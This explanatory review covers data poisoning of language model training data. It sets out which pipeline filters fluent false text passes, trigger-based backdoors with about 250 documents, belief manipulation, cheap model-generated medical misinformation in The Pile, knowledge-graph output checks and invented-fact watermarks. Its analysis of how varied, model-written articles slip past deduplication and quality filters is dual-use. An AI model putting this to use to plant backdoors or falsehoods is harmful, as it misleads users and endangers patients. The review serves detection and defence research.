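# Plausible False Text in Language Model Training Data: Detection, Coherence and Automated Generation

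## What false training text is and what a filter can see

A large language model learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large collection of documents, called its training data. Most of these documents come from the public web, and they contain many honest mistakes. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) lists substantial inaccuracies among the known defects of web text. Data poisoning means deliberately placing text in the training data to make the trained model behave in a chosen way. The planted text may be gibberish, or it may be ordinary prose with a wrong fact in it. The prose is harder to filter out because the software that cleans training data mostly measures how a text looks, which can be exactly the same whether the text is true or false.

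### How text reaches a model

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives document counts for nearly every step in preparing the models' web text. The developers started with 104 snapshots, ending in December 2024, of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages copied by an automated crawler. Extracting the readable text from the page code produced 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules on web address, length, symbols, repetition and language removed 84.6% of these. Deduplication, the removal of repeated or nearly repeated text, then cut the remaining 38.8 billion documents to 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each document for quality, and the developers used these scores and topic labels to decide how much of each sort of text to include.

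Pretraining, the longest stage of training, adjusts a model's parameters to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a large body of text. For the Olmo 3 models, that text was about 5.9 trillion tokens, three quarters of them from web pages. Continued pretraining does the same with further documents after the main run. *Olmo 3* describes two such stages, one with 100 billion tokens of selected text and practice tasks, the other with longer documents. Fine-tuning then turns the text predictor into an assistant by training it on a much smaller set of text, mostly example conversations.

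False text can enter at any stage of training, but a person is much more likely to check it at some stages than at others. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that companies often verify their fine-tuning data by hand, while pretraining sets are too large to check manually.

Language models also write some of the training text. A model that writes text for another model to train on is a teacher model, and a training document written by a model is a synthetic document. Developers use teacher models, for example, to write practice problems or turn messy web pages into clean prose. Rewriting can leave falsehoods in place. When Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put planted text through a rewriting step, the gibberish disappeared but about two thirds of the planted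 claims about brands remained.

### Backdoors, and poisoning without a trigger

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd string of characters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included planted documents pairing a trigger with gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally for a tester who doesn't know the trigger.

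Poisoning without a trigger means using false text to change the model's answers to ordinary questions, with no special cue in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also tested this, calling it belief manipulation. They chose 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of things to compare on a matter of fact, then wrote simulated chats in which the assistant always favoured one side of each pair. For the factual pairs, this was the wrong side. The chats made up 0.1% of a pretraining set of 100 billion tokens. After fine-tuning on clean data, the poisoned models still chose the side favoured in the chats more often than unpoisoned models did. One poisoned model gave the area of Texas as 121,500 square miles and that of California as 126,500, although Texas is larger by roughly 100,000 square miles.

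The figure of 250 documents is for the gibberish backdoor and should not be applied to false facts. Hardly any other text in the corpus mentions the backdoor's trigger, so the planted documents have no competition, whereas a false claim about Texas competes with every true page about Texas.

A backdoor is hard to notice in the model's behaviour, though its training documents can look very strange. Anyone can find a false fact by asking the model the right question, but the document it came from may look like any other. Zhang and colleagues expect that perplexity filters might catch their gibberish documents and that belief manipulation would get past most filters. They inferred this from how the texts look and did not run the filters.

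### Surface fit, internal consistency, fit with known facts

Three properties help describe false text. Surface fit is how closely its wording and statistics resemble ordinary training text. Internal consistency is how well the false statements agree with each other, within one document and across documents. Fit with known facts is how well a false statement agrees with the correct knowledge around it. The answer about Texas reads normally, so it has surface fit. It is also internally consistent, since the two areas it gives agree with its claim that Texas is the slightly smaller state, but it does not fit known facts.

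A text can have surface fit, internal consistency or fit with known facts without having the other two. A well-edited travel feature that names Copenhagen as the capital of France in its opening and Lyon further down has only surface fit. A badly extracted page of capital letters and stray symbols that repeats "FRANCE CAPITAL COPENHAGEN" forty times is consistent, but it looks like junk and contradicts a known fact. A false text can fit known facts only if the falsehood concerns something nobody has written about. For example, a few garbled event listings might mention the Pear Lantern Fair in the village of Nether Quillow, neither of which exists, with one listing putting the fair in June and another in October. The listings look like junk and contradict each other, but they don't contradict anything on record.

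The invented fair at Nether Quillow is harder to detect than the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France, because other pages are unlikely to contradict it. France has only one capital, so the Copenhagen claim conflicts with pages on French politics, Paris, Denmark and where the French president lives. A model trained on those pages gives a very high probability to "Paris" after the words "the capital of France is". But nobody publishes a page to record that a village does not exist. A model can only compare the fair with general expectations, such as that village fairs happen once a year and often at a weekend, and an invented description can meet all of those.

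Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) draw a related distinction in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They hypothesise that language models tolerate strange inputs well, and that the damaging data are those that change which answer follows a given input. For example, they expect that a model would learn "The capital of France is Copenhagen" if it met the sentence often enough, though they did not train a model to test this. In a small count, they pulled documents matching exam questions in four subjects from Common Crawl, and used a language model to sort them into those that supported the correct answer, those that refuted it, and the rest. Medical genetics had an average of 2.80 supporting documents and 0.23 refuting ones, a ratio of about twelve to one, and the ratio was higher in the other three subjects. Known facts like these have more documents supporting them than refuting them, whereas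 no document states that Nether Quillow does not exist.

The invention loses this protection if the writer puts the village in a real county with a complete list of parishes, or gives the fair two million visitors, because it then contradicts known facts.

### What each check measures

The checks that take the least compute are rules on length, repetition and symbols, which don't depend on what a sentence means. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) traces the standard set to Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. A typical rule requires at least two occurrences of very common English words such as "the" or "of". When Mohri and colleagues applied that rule by itself to a sample of Common Crawl, half of the tokens remained.

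*Olmo 3* describes three passes of deduplication. The first matched whole documents exactly and removed 67% of the pool. The second looked for near-copies by estimating how many short word sequences two documents share as a fraction of all the sequences in either, and removed 23% of what was left. The third cut passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across documents. These methods remove repeated text whether it is true or false. Two articles that make the same claim in different words share few sequences, so both stay. The developers later deliberately repeated some documents with high quality scores, so a false document that scored well could be used in training several times.

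Perplexity is a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. It is the exponential of the mean negative log-probability per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the measuring model assigns to each token given the ones before it. If four tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39. The mean is 1.39, and its exponential, the perplexity, is 4. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Replacing the last token with one of probability 1/1000 raises the perplexity to about 16. But in a 400-token article whose perplexity would otherwise be 4, the same replacement raises it only to 4.06, which is too small a change for a filter that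 scores whole documents to detect.

Perplexity is only loosely connected with truth. The sentence about France has a higher perplexity when it ends in "Copenhagen" than when it ends in "Paris", but a true sentence containing a rare surname also has a higher perplexity than a false platitude. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish models, still lists perplexity filtering among its cleaning steps, while the web pipeline in *Olmo 3* relies on a classifier.

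Such a classifier is the usual form of quality filter. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out how it works. The developer picks a small trusted collection, turns its documents and a sample of ordinary web documents into vectors, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Every web document then gets a score, and the developer keeps the top fraction. An ideal classifier would give document x the score

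$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{HQ}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{HQ}}(x) + p_{\mathrm{LQ}}(x)}$$

where the two terms are the probability of such a document in the trusted (high-quality) collection and in the ordinary (low-quality) one. Truth has no term in the formula. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that "quality" in this sense lies close to similarity of style or subject. For *Olmo 3* the trusted examples were explanatory answers from a Reddit forum together with instruction and chat data, so a confident, patient explanation of how Copenhagen became the capital of France might score rather well. The filter can err against good text too: *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites a finding that classifiers of this type may discard high-quality writing in dialect or colloquial language.

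The last check is a language model judge, which reads a document and returns a score or verdict. The question in its prompt determines what it tests. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality, then trained a classifier on those scores to filter the rest of the corpus. Such a judge may lower a page's score for a glaring error, but it rates usefulness for teaching rather than accuracy.

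A judge can also check truth directly, claim by claim. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) measures the share of individual claims in its training data that reference documents support. This tests truth only as far as the documents cover the claims, and it did not identify the best training data. Text filtered by the model's own internal judgement had fewer supported claims than text filtered against outside documents, but training on it led to more factual output.

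Among the common checks, only a judge given a factual question tests whether text is true. The rest measure form, repetition, predictability or resemblance. They also work on whole documents, and Graf and colleagues note that nobody designed them to find planted text.

### Three harmless texts on the way through

The table compares how each check handles three texts. The first is a string of random "words" of three to eight letters, like those Mohri and colleagues mixed into their training data. The second is a fluent travel article with one sentence that names Copenhagen as the capital of France. The third is a set of five differently worded articles on the Pear Lantern Fair, which all give the same village, October date and founding year. The outcomes are inferences from how each check works, not measurements.

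| Check | Random string | False capital | Invented fair, five articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, symbols, common words | Normal length and symbols; fails on common words and language | Passes | Pass |
| Deduplication | Passes, as each string is new | Passes; exact copies shrink to one | Pass, as the wording differs |
| Perplexity of the whole document | Very high; fails | Slightly raised; passes | Ordinary; pass |
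| Quality classifier | Low score | Scores like other travel writing | Score like other local news |
| Judge, question about quality | Rejects | Probably accepts | Accepts |
| Judge, question about truth | No claim to test | Rejects | No evidence either way |

Several checks stop the random string, the text that matters least. Mohri and colleagues found that the harm from such strings shrank as their models grew. Gibberish does matter when it is placed beside a trigger, which is how Souly and colleagues built their backdoor. The false capital passes every check except a factual question, which catches it easily because the judge's training data so often name Paris as the capital.

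The Pear Lantern Fair is the difficult case because a judge asked whether the articles are true has nothing to compare them with, so it should answer "unsupported". It would give the same answer for a real village fete that only one parish newsletter covered. A developer who deleted every unsupported claim would therefore remove a lot of true local knowledge as well as the false articles. A check for agreement between sources would do worse, since it would find five articles that don't contradict each other.

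This leaves three questions for anyone who builds or audits training data. The first, detection, is how much planted text gets through real pipelines and whether any tool can identify a fluent falsehood. The second, coherence, is how consistent a falsehood must be, both internally and with known facts, before a model adopts it, and whether models adopt mutually consistent errors more readily than scattered ones. The third, automated generation, is whether a teacher model can write thousands of such documents that are consistent with one another.

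## Medical misinformation in The Pile

Medical misinformation, like the false capital of France, can be fluent text that contradicts the rest of the corpus, but it is more serious. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced a small share of The Pile with false medical articles generated by a teacher model. The Pile is an open training corpus of 22 collections, ranging from research papers and patents to film subtitles and web pages. Models trained on the altered corpus produced harmful medical text more often than a matched control but scored about as well on medical exams.

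### The corpus and the false articles

In their supplement, Alber and colleagues class a collection as vulnerable if a version gathered today could include text that the public added without structured human review. Seven of the 22 collections qualify, including Common Crawl, GitHub, Stack Exchange and YouTube subtitles. Most of the medical terms come from PubMed, the United States' national index of medical research, which they class as stable. But Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that about 27.4% of the medical concepts come from unmoderated web sources.

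Alber and colleagues check training documents only by sorting them by source, which tests who could have written a text, not whether it is true. They class Wikipedia as stable, although they concede that vandalism of its less popular articles may go unnoticed. Peer-reviewed collections also contain old papers recommending treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

The false articles covered general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports 20 topics in each field. Some topics were targets, and the researchers left the others alone as controls. The supplement gives 5,000 false articles per target and 50,000 in all, which makes ten targets. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, reports a total of 150,000 articles, which would fit ten targets in each of the three fields. A separate experiment covered vaccines.

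The articles, which averaged 600 tokens, imitated medical research papers but contradicted known facts and accepted practice. NYU Langone, the senior author's hospital system, describes one as a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. It is less clear whether the articles were consistent with each other, because nothing in the published design made the 5,000 articles on each topic agree. One article could invent a danger of a procedure while another denied a real one.

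### What the articles cost

The teacher model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old. Alber and colleagues paid less than $100 for 50,000 articles, or about a fifth of a cent each. In a passage of the paper that Tangermann quotes, they put the cost of 2,000 vaccine articles at $5. They estimate that a similar attack on Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100.

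This is good evidence that generating many articles was already cheap with an old model. It is much weaker evidence that a teacher model can write thousands of documents that support one another, since these articles didn't have to support each other. The price also covers only the writing, not the work of getting the articles into a corpus and past its filters.

The LLaMA 2 estimate also depends on the assumption that a larger corpus needs proportionally more false text. Forty thousand articles of about 500 tokens each total 20 million tokens, or 0.001% of LLaMA 2's 2 trillion training tokens. The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested did not need proportionally more poisoned text in a larger corpus, but it had no true text to compete with. The assumption may hold better for medical claims, though Alber and colleagues did not test it on a model the size of LLaMA 2.

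### Doses and training

Alber and colleagues first trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters each, one on the original corpus and six on poisoned versions. The six evidently covered every combination of three fields and two poisoning rates, 0.5% and 1% of the training tokens. They trained each model on 31.4 billion tokens. They also trained a second set of models, with 4 billion parameters each, on 104.7 billion tokens per model, some at much lower poisoning rates.

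The researchers left The Pile unchanged and modified the training program to draw some of its text at random from the false articles. At the 0.5% rate, these articles supplied an average of 5,242 tokens in each batch of about a million. This reproduces training on a corpus into which the false text has already been thoroughly mixed. No quality filter or deduplication step could remove any of the false text, so the poisoning rates describe what reached the model. An attacker who lost half of the planted articles to filtering would need to plant twice as many to reach the same rate.

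The two higher rates also required repeating the false articles. Fifty thousand articles of 600 tokens make 30 million tokens, while 0.5% of 31.4 billion is 157 million, so each article must have appeared about five times on average, and about ten times at the 1% rate. Ordinary deduplication would have removed those copies. At these rates, the false articles were probably also a large part of the training text on their topics. According to TechSpot, about 4.5% of The Pile's documents mention any of the 60 topics, while at the 1% rate, false articles on only ten topics made up 1% of all tokens.

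Neither point applies to the lowest dose. At 0.001%, the 4-billion-parameter model was trained on about one million false tokens, or fewer than 2,000 articles, and no article had to be repeated.

### Harm at one token in 100,000

Alber and colleagues measured harm by having the models complete sentences from openings such as the name of a condition, or a synonym for it, followed by "is", "symptoms" or "treatment". These prompts contained no trick, although Artsi and colleagues call them adversarial, and the poisoning did not rely on a trigger. The vaccine openings were slanted towards harms, since half of the ten mentioned risks, dangers, side effects or what a vaccine "may cause". The comparison with the clean model is fair because it received the same openings, but the rates may not carry over to other questions.

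People then read hundreds of the resulting passages and judged whether each could harm a patient. The lowest dose that produced a statistically significant rise in harmful passages was 0.001% of the training tokens. Tangermann quotes the paper's finding that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content".

The 4.8% increase could mean 4.8 percentage points or a rise of 4.8% relative to the clean model's rate. Carew, who summarised the paper for physicians, gives a P value of 0.03836, which means that if the poisoning had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance in about 4% of such comparisons. If, for illustration, 10% of the clean model's passages were harmful, a rise of 4.8 percentage points, to 14.8%, would produce that P value with roughly 300 graded passages from each model. A relative rise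 of 4.8%, to about 10.5%, would need about 25,000. The graders read hundreds, so the figure is almost certainly in percentage points.

An extra five harmful passages in every hundred would matter a great deal in a medical product, but the evidence for the exact dose is weak. The P value is only just below the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the researchers reached it after testing higher doses, which makes a chance result more likely. A test on graded passages also ignores variation between training runs, and two clean models trained with different random seeds might differ somewhat in how often they produce harmful text. Souly and colleagues trained three models with different seeds for each of their pretraining setups, which makes their result easier to trust on this point. It is safer to conclude that fluent false articles can make a small model's medical text worse at low doses than to treat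 0.001% as a threshold.

The experiment also leaves unclear what the models learned. The graders recorded whether a passage was harmful, not whether it repeated a particular planted claim, so a model could do badly by adopting specific falsehoods or by becoming less reliable about medicine in general. TechSpot reports that the poisoned models also produced more harmful text on medical topics that the false articles had not targeted, which suggests that at least some of the effect was general. The experiment therefore can't show how consistent a falsehood must be before a model adopts it. Later experiments that taught models a single false fact through many varied documents are a better test.

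### Why the exam scores stayed level

Alber and colleagues found that the poisoned models performed about as well as the clean one on five medical benchmarks and on two tests of general language ability, LAMBADA and HellaSwag. The medical benchmarks were MedQA, with 1,273 test questions from American licensing exams; MedMCQA, with 4,183 from Indian entrance exams; PubMedQA, with 500 questions on research abstracts; and two medical parts of the general exam MMLU, with 272 and 265 questions. The researchers averaged each model's answers to the medical questions over every order of the answer options, because models tend to favour certain positions.

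The main reason is that the false articles covered few topics and the exams cover many. MedMCQA spans more than 2,000 topics. If its 4,183 questions were spread evenly, about 21 would concern ten targeted topics. A model that got all 21 wrong would score half a percentage point lower than a clean model that got them all right. The random error on a 4,183-question score is about 0.7 points, so the total would not reveal even this complete failure.

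The question format also hides some of the damage. In a multiple-choice exam, the model only has to rank the given options, which may not include a planted claim, whereas in free text it can produce the claim unprompted. PubMedQA supplies the abstract that contains the answer, so it tests reading more than memory. Small models trained on general text probably do little better than guessing on licensing exams, so their scores have little room to fall.

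The same pattern appears in larger models and at a different stage of training. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* that models fine-tuned on poisoned data scored as well as clean models on MedQA, PubMedQA and MedMCQA.

A benchmark average is therefore nearly useless for detecting this kind of poisoning, and a bigger exam of the same sort would not help much. The damage showed up when people asked about the targeted topics and read the answers, which Alber and colleagues could do because they had chosen the topics. An auditor who suspects poisoning but doesn't know the subject would have to question the model directly on every topic where a false answer could hurt someone, with enough questions on each to detect a difference of a few percentage points.

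### Three repairs that did not work

The researchers tried three ways to reduce the harm after training. They added an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine and avoid dangerous advice. They tried retrieval, in which a search program finds a relevant document, in this case from 23 million PubMed abstracts, and puts it in front of the prompt. They also took a model that had received a 0.1% dose and fine-tuned it on 16,407 medical questions with answers. None of the three significantly reduced the rate of harmful passages.

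Alber and colleagues' tests of cautionary instructions and retrieval were weak, as they partly acknowledge. Their models had never been trained to follow instructions, so they would treat a request to be careful as more text to continue. The retrieval test used only 20 or 30 prompts (the supplement gives both numbers), and the search returned nine distinct abstracts. Both methods were tested on the model with the 0.001% dose of misinformation, whose excess of harmful passages was barely detectable, so even a complete fix would have been hard to distinguish from no effect. The results provide little evidence about whether the same methods would work on a current chat model.

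### Checking answers against a graph

As a defence, Alber and colleagues recommend using a knowledge graph to check the model's output, without changing the model. A knowledge graph is a database of facts stored as triplets, each consisting of a concept, a relationship and a second concept. They took theirs from BIOS, a graph that other researchers compiled automatically from PubMed. After removing synonyms, they had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets.

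Suppose a model writes that aspirin treats haemorrhagic stroke, which is false because this kind of stroke is bleeding in the brain. GPT-4 first extracts the claim as a triplet (aspirin, treats, haemorrhagic stroke). A small embedding model, which turns phrases into lists of numbers so that similar meanings lie close together, then finds the nearest concepts and relationship in the graph. This lets "lung cancer" match "lung carcinoma". If there is an exact match, the program discards the approximate ones. It then looks for the complete triplet and flags the claim because the graph has no entry in which aspirin may treat haemorrhagic stroke.

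The embedding model tended to match "does not treat" with "may treat", so the program checks for negations separately and reverses the result when it finds one. It then correctly accepts the statement that aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke.

Alber and colleagues report two main measures for whole passages. Recall is the share of harmful passages that the check flags, and it was 91.9%. Precision is the share of flagged passages that really are harmful, and it was 80.3%. The F1 score combines the two:

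$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

This gives 85.7%, even though the check flagged more than half of the harmless passages. For every 100 harmful passages, it caught 92 and missed 8. At a precision of 80.3%, it also flagged about 23 harmless passages, for a total of 31 errors. The supplement gives the accuracy as 78.1%, so those 31 errors were 21.9% of all passages. The total was therefore about 140 passages, of which 40 were harmless, and the check flagged 23 of those 40.

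If all the figures describe the same set of passages, the check flagged more than half of the harmless ones. A program that flagged everything would have had an F1 score of 83.3% on that set.

| Version of the check | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS graph, claims extracted by GPT-4 | 91.9% | 80.3% | 85.7% | 78.1% |
| BIOS graph, claims extracted by hand | 93.0% | 80.9% | 86.5% | 85.5% |
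| UMLS graph, claims extracted by GPT-4 | 94.5% | 72.1% | 81.8% | 69.9% |
| Flagging every passage (calculated) | 100% | 71% | 83% | 71% |

The hand-extraction row doesn't fit the same mix of passages. By the same arithmetic, about half its passages were harmful, and the check flagged roughly a fifth of the harmless ones. If the sets were otherwise comparable, GPT-4's extraction caused many of the false alarms.

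The test set's mix of harmful and harmless passages matters because a deployed model would produce a much smaller share of harmful ones. If 50 of 1,000 passages were harmful, a check with the main version's error rates would flag 46 of them and more than 500 harmless passages. Only about 8% of its flags would be correct, so a doctor would soon learn to ignore them.

### Where the graph falls short

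Most of the problems come from treating a missing entry as a sign that a claim is false. The researchers also tried UMLS, a large American database of medical vocabulary, and found that it held only about 11% of the true relationships they needed. For example, it had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that removes the appendix. The UMLS version still had the highest recall of the three they tested, because it matched so few true claims that it flagged nearly everything, including the harmful passages.

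The same gaps in the graph cause the opposite error when a sentence denies a relationship. If the graph lacks a true relationship, the rule for denials counts a sentence denying it as correct. With UMLS, the false statement that appendectomy does not treat appendicitis could have passed as correct for this reason.

When the researchers took triplets from the graph itself and shuffled some to make false ones, the F1 score was 99.3%. The lookup works almost perfectly when the graph contains every true claim in the same wording. Real answers use different wording and include true claims that the graph lacks. The check would flag a correct report of a new finding until someone added it to the graph. The triplet for an abandoned treatment may stay in the graph for years, so the check could still accept that treatment. The triplets also don't include doses or patients' ages, so the right drug in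 the wrong amount can pass.

A judge of truth faces the same difficulties with the Pear Lantern Fair. Medicine is an easier case because much of its knowledge is recorded, and much of that is already in a knowledge graph. General detectors of false text have no such graph.

NYU Langone describes the check as independent of the model and able to run in near real time on consumer hardware, though the version in the paper sends its text to GPT-4 for extraction. The check screens a model's outputs but does not find the false articles in the training data or repair the poisoned model. Applying it to training documents would require extracting the claims from every medical page in the corpus, and at the error rates above it would discard more than half of the harmless pages.

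## Invented facts used as ownership marks

Text about something invented, like the Pear Lantern Fair, contradicts much less existing knowledge than the false medical articles did. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, planted text of this kind for a benign purpose. They wrote articles about an invented dessert called Heritage Pie, so that a publisher could add such articles to its own collection and later show that a model had trained on that collection. Like poisoned data, an ownership mark works only if it gets past the filters and the model learns it, so tests of these marks are also evidence about planted falsehoods in general.

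### From false streets to random strings

Mapmakers used to add a nonexistent street or town to their maps, and dictionary editors used to include an invented entry (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, 2024). If the same street turned up on a rival's map, the rival had copied. A language model doesn't display its training data, so the owner of a text has to infer from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on that text.

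Meeus and colleagues inserted machine-written sequences into public-domain books that were then used to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They compared the model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts the text better, on these sequences and on similar ones that were not in the training data. They measured the difference by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen planted sequence scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen new one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For sequences of 100 tokens, the AUC was 0.748 with 1,000 repetitions and 0.639 with 100. For sequences of 25 tokens, it stayed near 0.5 even with 1,000 repetitions.

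*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) used random strings of characters and added a statistical guarantee. The owner draws one string at random from a huge set and appends it to every document. If a model never trained on the documents, there is no reason to expect that string to be more predictable to it than the others. According to *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024), the owner must show that the true string ranks in the top 1% of all possible strings to keep false accusations below 1%. Because the string is drawn at random, the owner doesn't need to train a matched control model, which someone with a few thousand articles could not afford.

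### Heritage Pie and three filters

To build a mark, Cui and colleagues had one teacher model invent a name and list real options for a few details. They picked one option at random from each list, then had a second model write many different articles about the result. One mark, Heritage Pie, was an Argentinian dessert containing pheasant, okra and papaya. The recipe is strange because its details were picked at random, which is necessary for the same reason as in Wei and colleagues' test. The researchers also invented a garment, an artwork and a building, and excluded medicine, medical instruments and weapons.

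They compared this mark with older types in a 10-million-token sample of Dolma, an open training corpus. The random string was 10 characters long and appeared 10 times. The repeated text was a 100-token passage of ordinary English that appeared 25 times. The published version of the paper adds altered copies, which are 25 versions of one such passage with 32 tokens replaced in each. The researchers inserted all of these into existing documents, but added the 25 articles on Heritage Pie, also 100 tokens each, as new documents.

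The first filter, exact deduplication, removes passages of about 50 words or more that recur across documents. It removed roughly half of the repeated texts. It missed the random string, which was too short, and the Heritage Pie articles, where the longest recurring wording was "The Heritage Pie is a", which appeared five times.

The second filter looks for near-copies. It treats two documents as duplicates if their edit similarity is above 0.8:

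$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d(a, b)}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

Here d(a, b) is the edit distance between texts a and b, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. The highest similarity between any two marked documents was 0.29 for the random string, 0.63 for the repeated text and 0.48 for Heritage Pie, so all three passed. The first two figures are low mainly because the marks sat inside unrelated documents of about 300 words. Only the Heritage Pie figure measures how much the marks themselves differ. For the most similar pair of articles, turning one into the other would take edits amounting to about half its length.

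Cui and colleagues designed the third filter to find marks. For every sequence of 5, 10 or 20 words or word fragments in the corpus, it counts how often the sequence occurs and computes a small language model's loss on it. Ordinary text occupies a certain region on a plot of frequency against loss. The random strings, repeated texts and altered copies fell outside that region, but the Heritage Pie articles fell inside it.

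| Filter | Random string | Repeated text | Altered copies | Heritage Pie articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact deduplication | Passes | About half removed | Passes | Passes |
| Near-copy deduplication | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Frequency and loss | Caught | Caught | Caught | Passes |

The articles passed all three filters because the filters compare wording, while the articles share a set of facts. Each article states those facts in new sentences, so few sequences of text recur across the articles. A language model wrote the sentences, so they are about as predictable to another language model as other prose.

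Only the third filter separates Heritage Pie from all the older marks, and the evidence for it is thin. Cui and colleagues report only a plot and a pass-or-fail result. They write that removing the articles would also discard a large portion of the corpus, but they don't say how large. Meeus and colleagues found that the perplexity filters developers already use did not affect their traps, so a filter on loss alone may miss even repeated text.

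The deduplication test was also very small. The Olmo 3 models trained on roughly 590,000 times as much text as the sample contained. The 25 articles make 300 pairs, with a highest similarity of 0.48. The 1,000 articles used in a later experiment make almost 500,000 pairs, and some of those would probably be closer. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, also mention semantic deduplication, which removes documents whose vectors lie close together even if the wording differs. It would be likely to remove many of 25 articles about one pie, but also many of 25 newspaper reports of one real event. Cui and colleagues did not test semantic deduplication, a quality classifier or a complete web pipeline.

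### Testing whether the model learned the fact

To measure learning, Cui and colleagues computed the model's loss on a plain statement of the invented fact, such as that Heritage Pie comes from Argentina. They compared it with the loss on 1,000 control statements that had other details drawn from the same lists, such as France for the country or turkey for the meat. The z-score expresses the difference in standard deviations:

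$$z = \frac{\text{loss}_{\text{watermark}} - \mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the losses on the control statements. For example, if the controls average 5.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2 and the true statement has a loss of 4.6, then z is −3. The researchers counted z values below −1.7 as significant, which corresponds to a P value of about 0.05.

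More details make the mark stronger. Each list has 50 options, so a model not trained on the invented facts would still rank Argentina first among the countries one time in 50. Four details allow 6.25 million combinations, so a strong preference for the right one is very hard to attribute to chance.

The researchers trained 160-million-parameter models from scratch on 100 million tokens of Dolma plus varying numbers of articles. With 256 or more articles, the result was significant at every article length tested, from 100 to 500 words. The researchers quadrupled the number of articles at each step, so for the lengths that needed the most articles, the smallest sufficient number could be anywhere between 64 and 256.

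It is a coincidence that 256 is close to the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. They found that about the same number worked across their models, whereas the Heritage Pie mark weakened when Cui and colleagues trained a model of the same size on a billion tokens. Competition from true text can't explain the weakening, because there is no true text about Heritage Pie. Model size may be part of the explanation, since Wei and colleagues found that their marks weakened as the corpus grew but stayed strong if the model grew too. *Hubble* (2025) studies this dilution at a much larger scale, with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters trained on 100 and 500 billion tokens.

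Cui and colleagues could not afford to train large models from scratch, so they continued pretraining two finished models, OLMo-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 100 million tokens with 1,000 Heritage Pie articles. They then fine-tuned both on quiz questions and asked each question about the pie 100 times. Averaged over the four details, OLMo-7B gave the planted answer 76.5% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 69.3%. The loss test remained significant after fine-tuning, with z-scores of −4.6 and −4.83.

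These recall figures are high partly because the models trained on the articles in the last stretch of pretraining, where a thousand articles of 500 words made up about half a percent of the text. Spread through the 2.5 trillion tokens of OLMo-7B's original training, they would have made up about 0.00002%, and the model would have trained on a great deal of other text afterwards. One round of quiz questions is also much milder than the fine-tuning that a commercial chat model receives, and it practises the same skill that the test requires. *SLIM* (2026), which proposes a rival mark, objects that the method depends on this kind of fine-tuning and on particular prompts.

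### Repetition or variety

A model learns repeated wording most easily, but deduplication removes it. Cui and colleagues measured this trade-off with four sets of articles on Heritage Pie: one article repeated, paraphrases of it, separately written articles, and separately written articles in different styles such as news and forum posts. The mark became weaker as the wording varied more, but with enough articles all four sets produced marks of similar strength. A writer who varies the wording therefore needs more articles for the same effect, but generating them with a model takes very little effort.

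Shilov and colleagues measured the same trade-off for near-copies. They fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter model from the copyright trap study on 100 books, each with a different 100-token sequence inserted ten times.

| Ten insertions per book | AUC |
|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0.90 |
| 4 tokens replaced in each further copy | 0.87 |
| 32 tokens replaced in each further copy | 0.68 |
| For comparison, a single insertion | 0.59 |

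The second and third rows are higher than the last, so the model did not treat each altered copy as an unrelated text. The effects of overlapping fragments evidently add up. Ntumba reports in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* that, in a 2026 follow-up, copies with 10% of their content changed kept 60–80% of the effect of exact copies.

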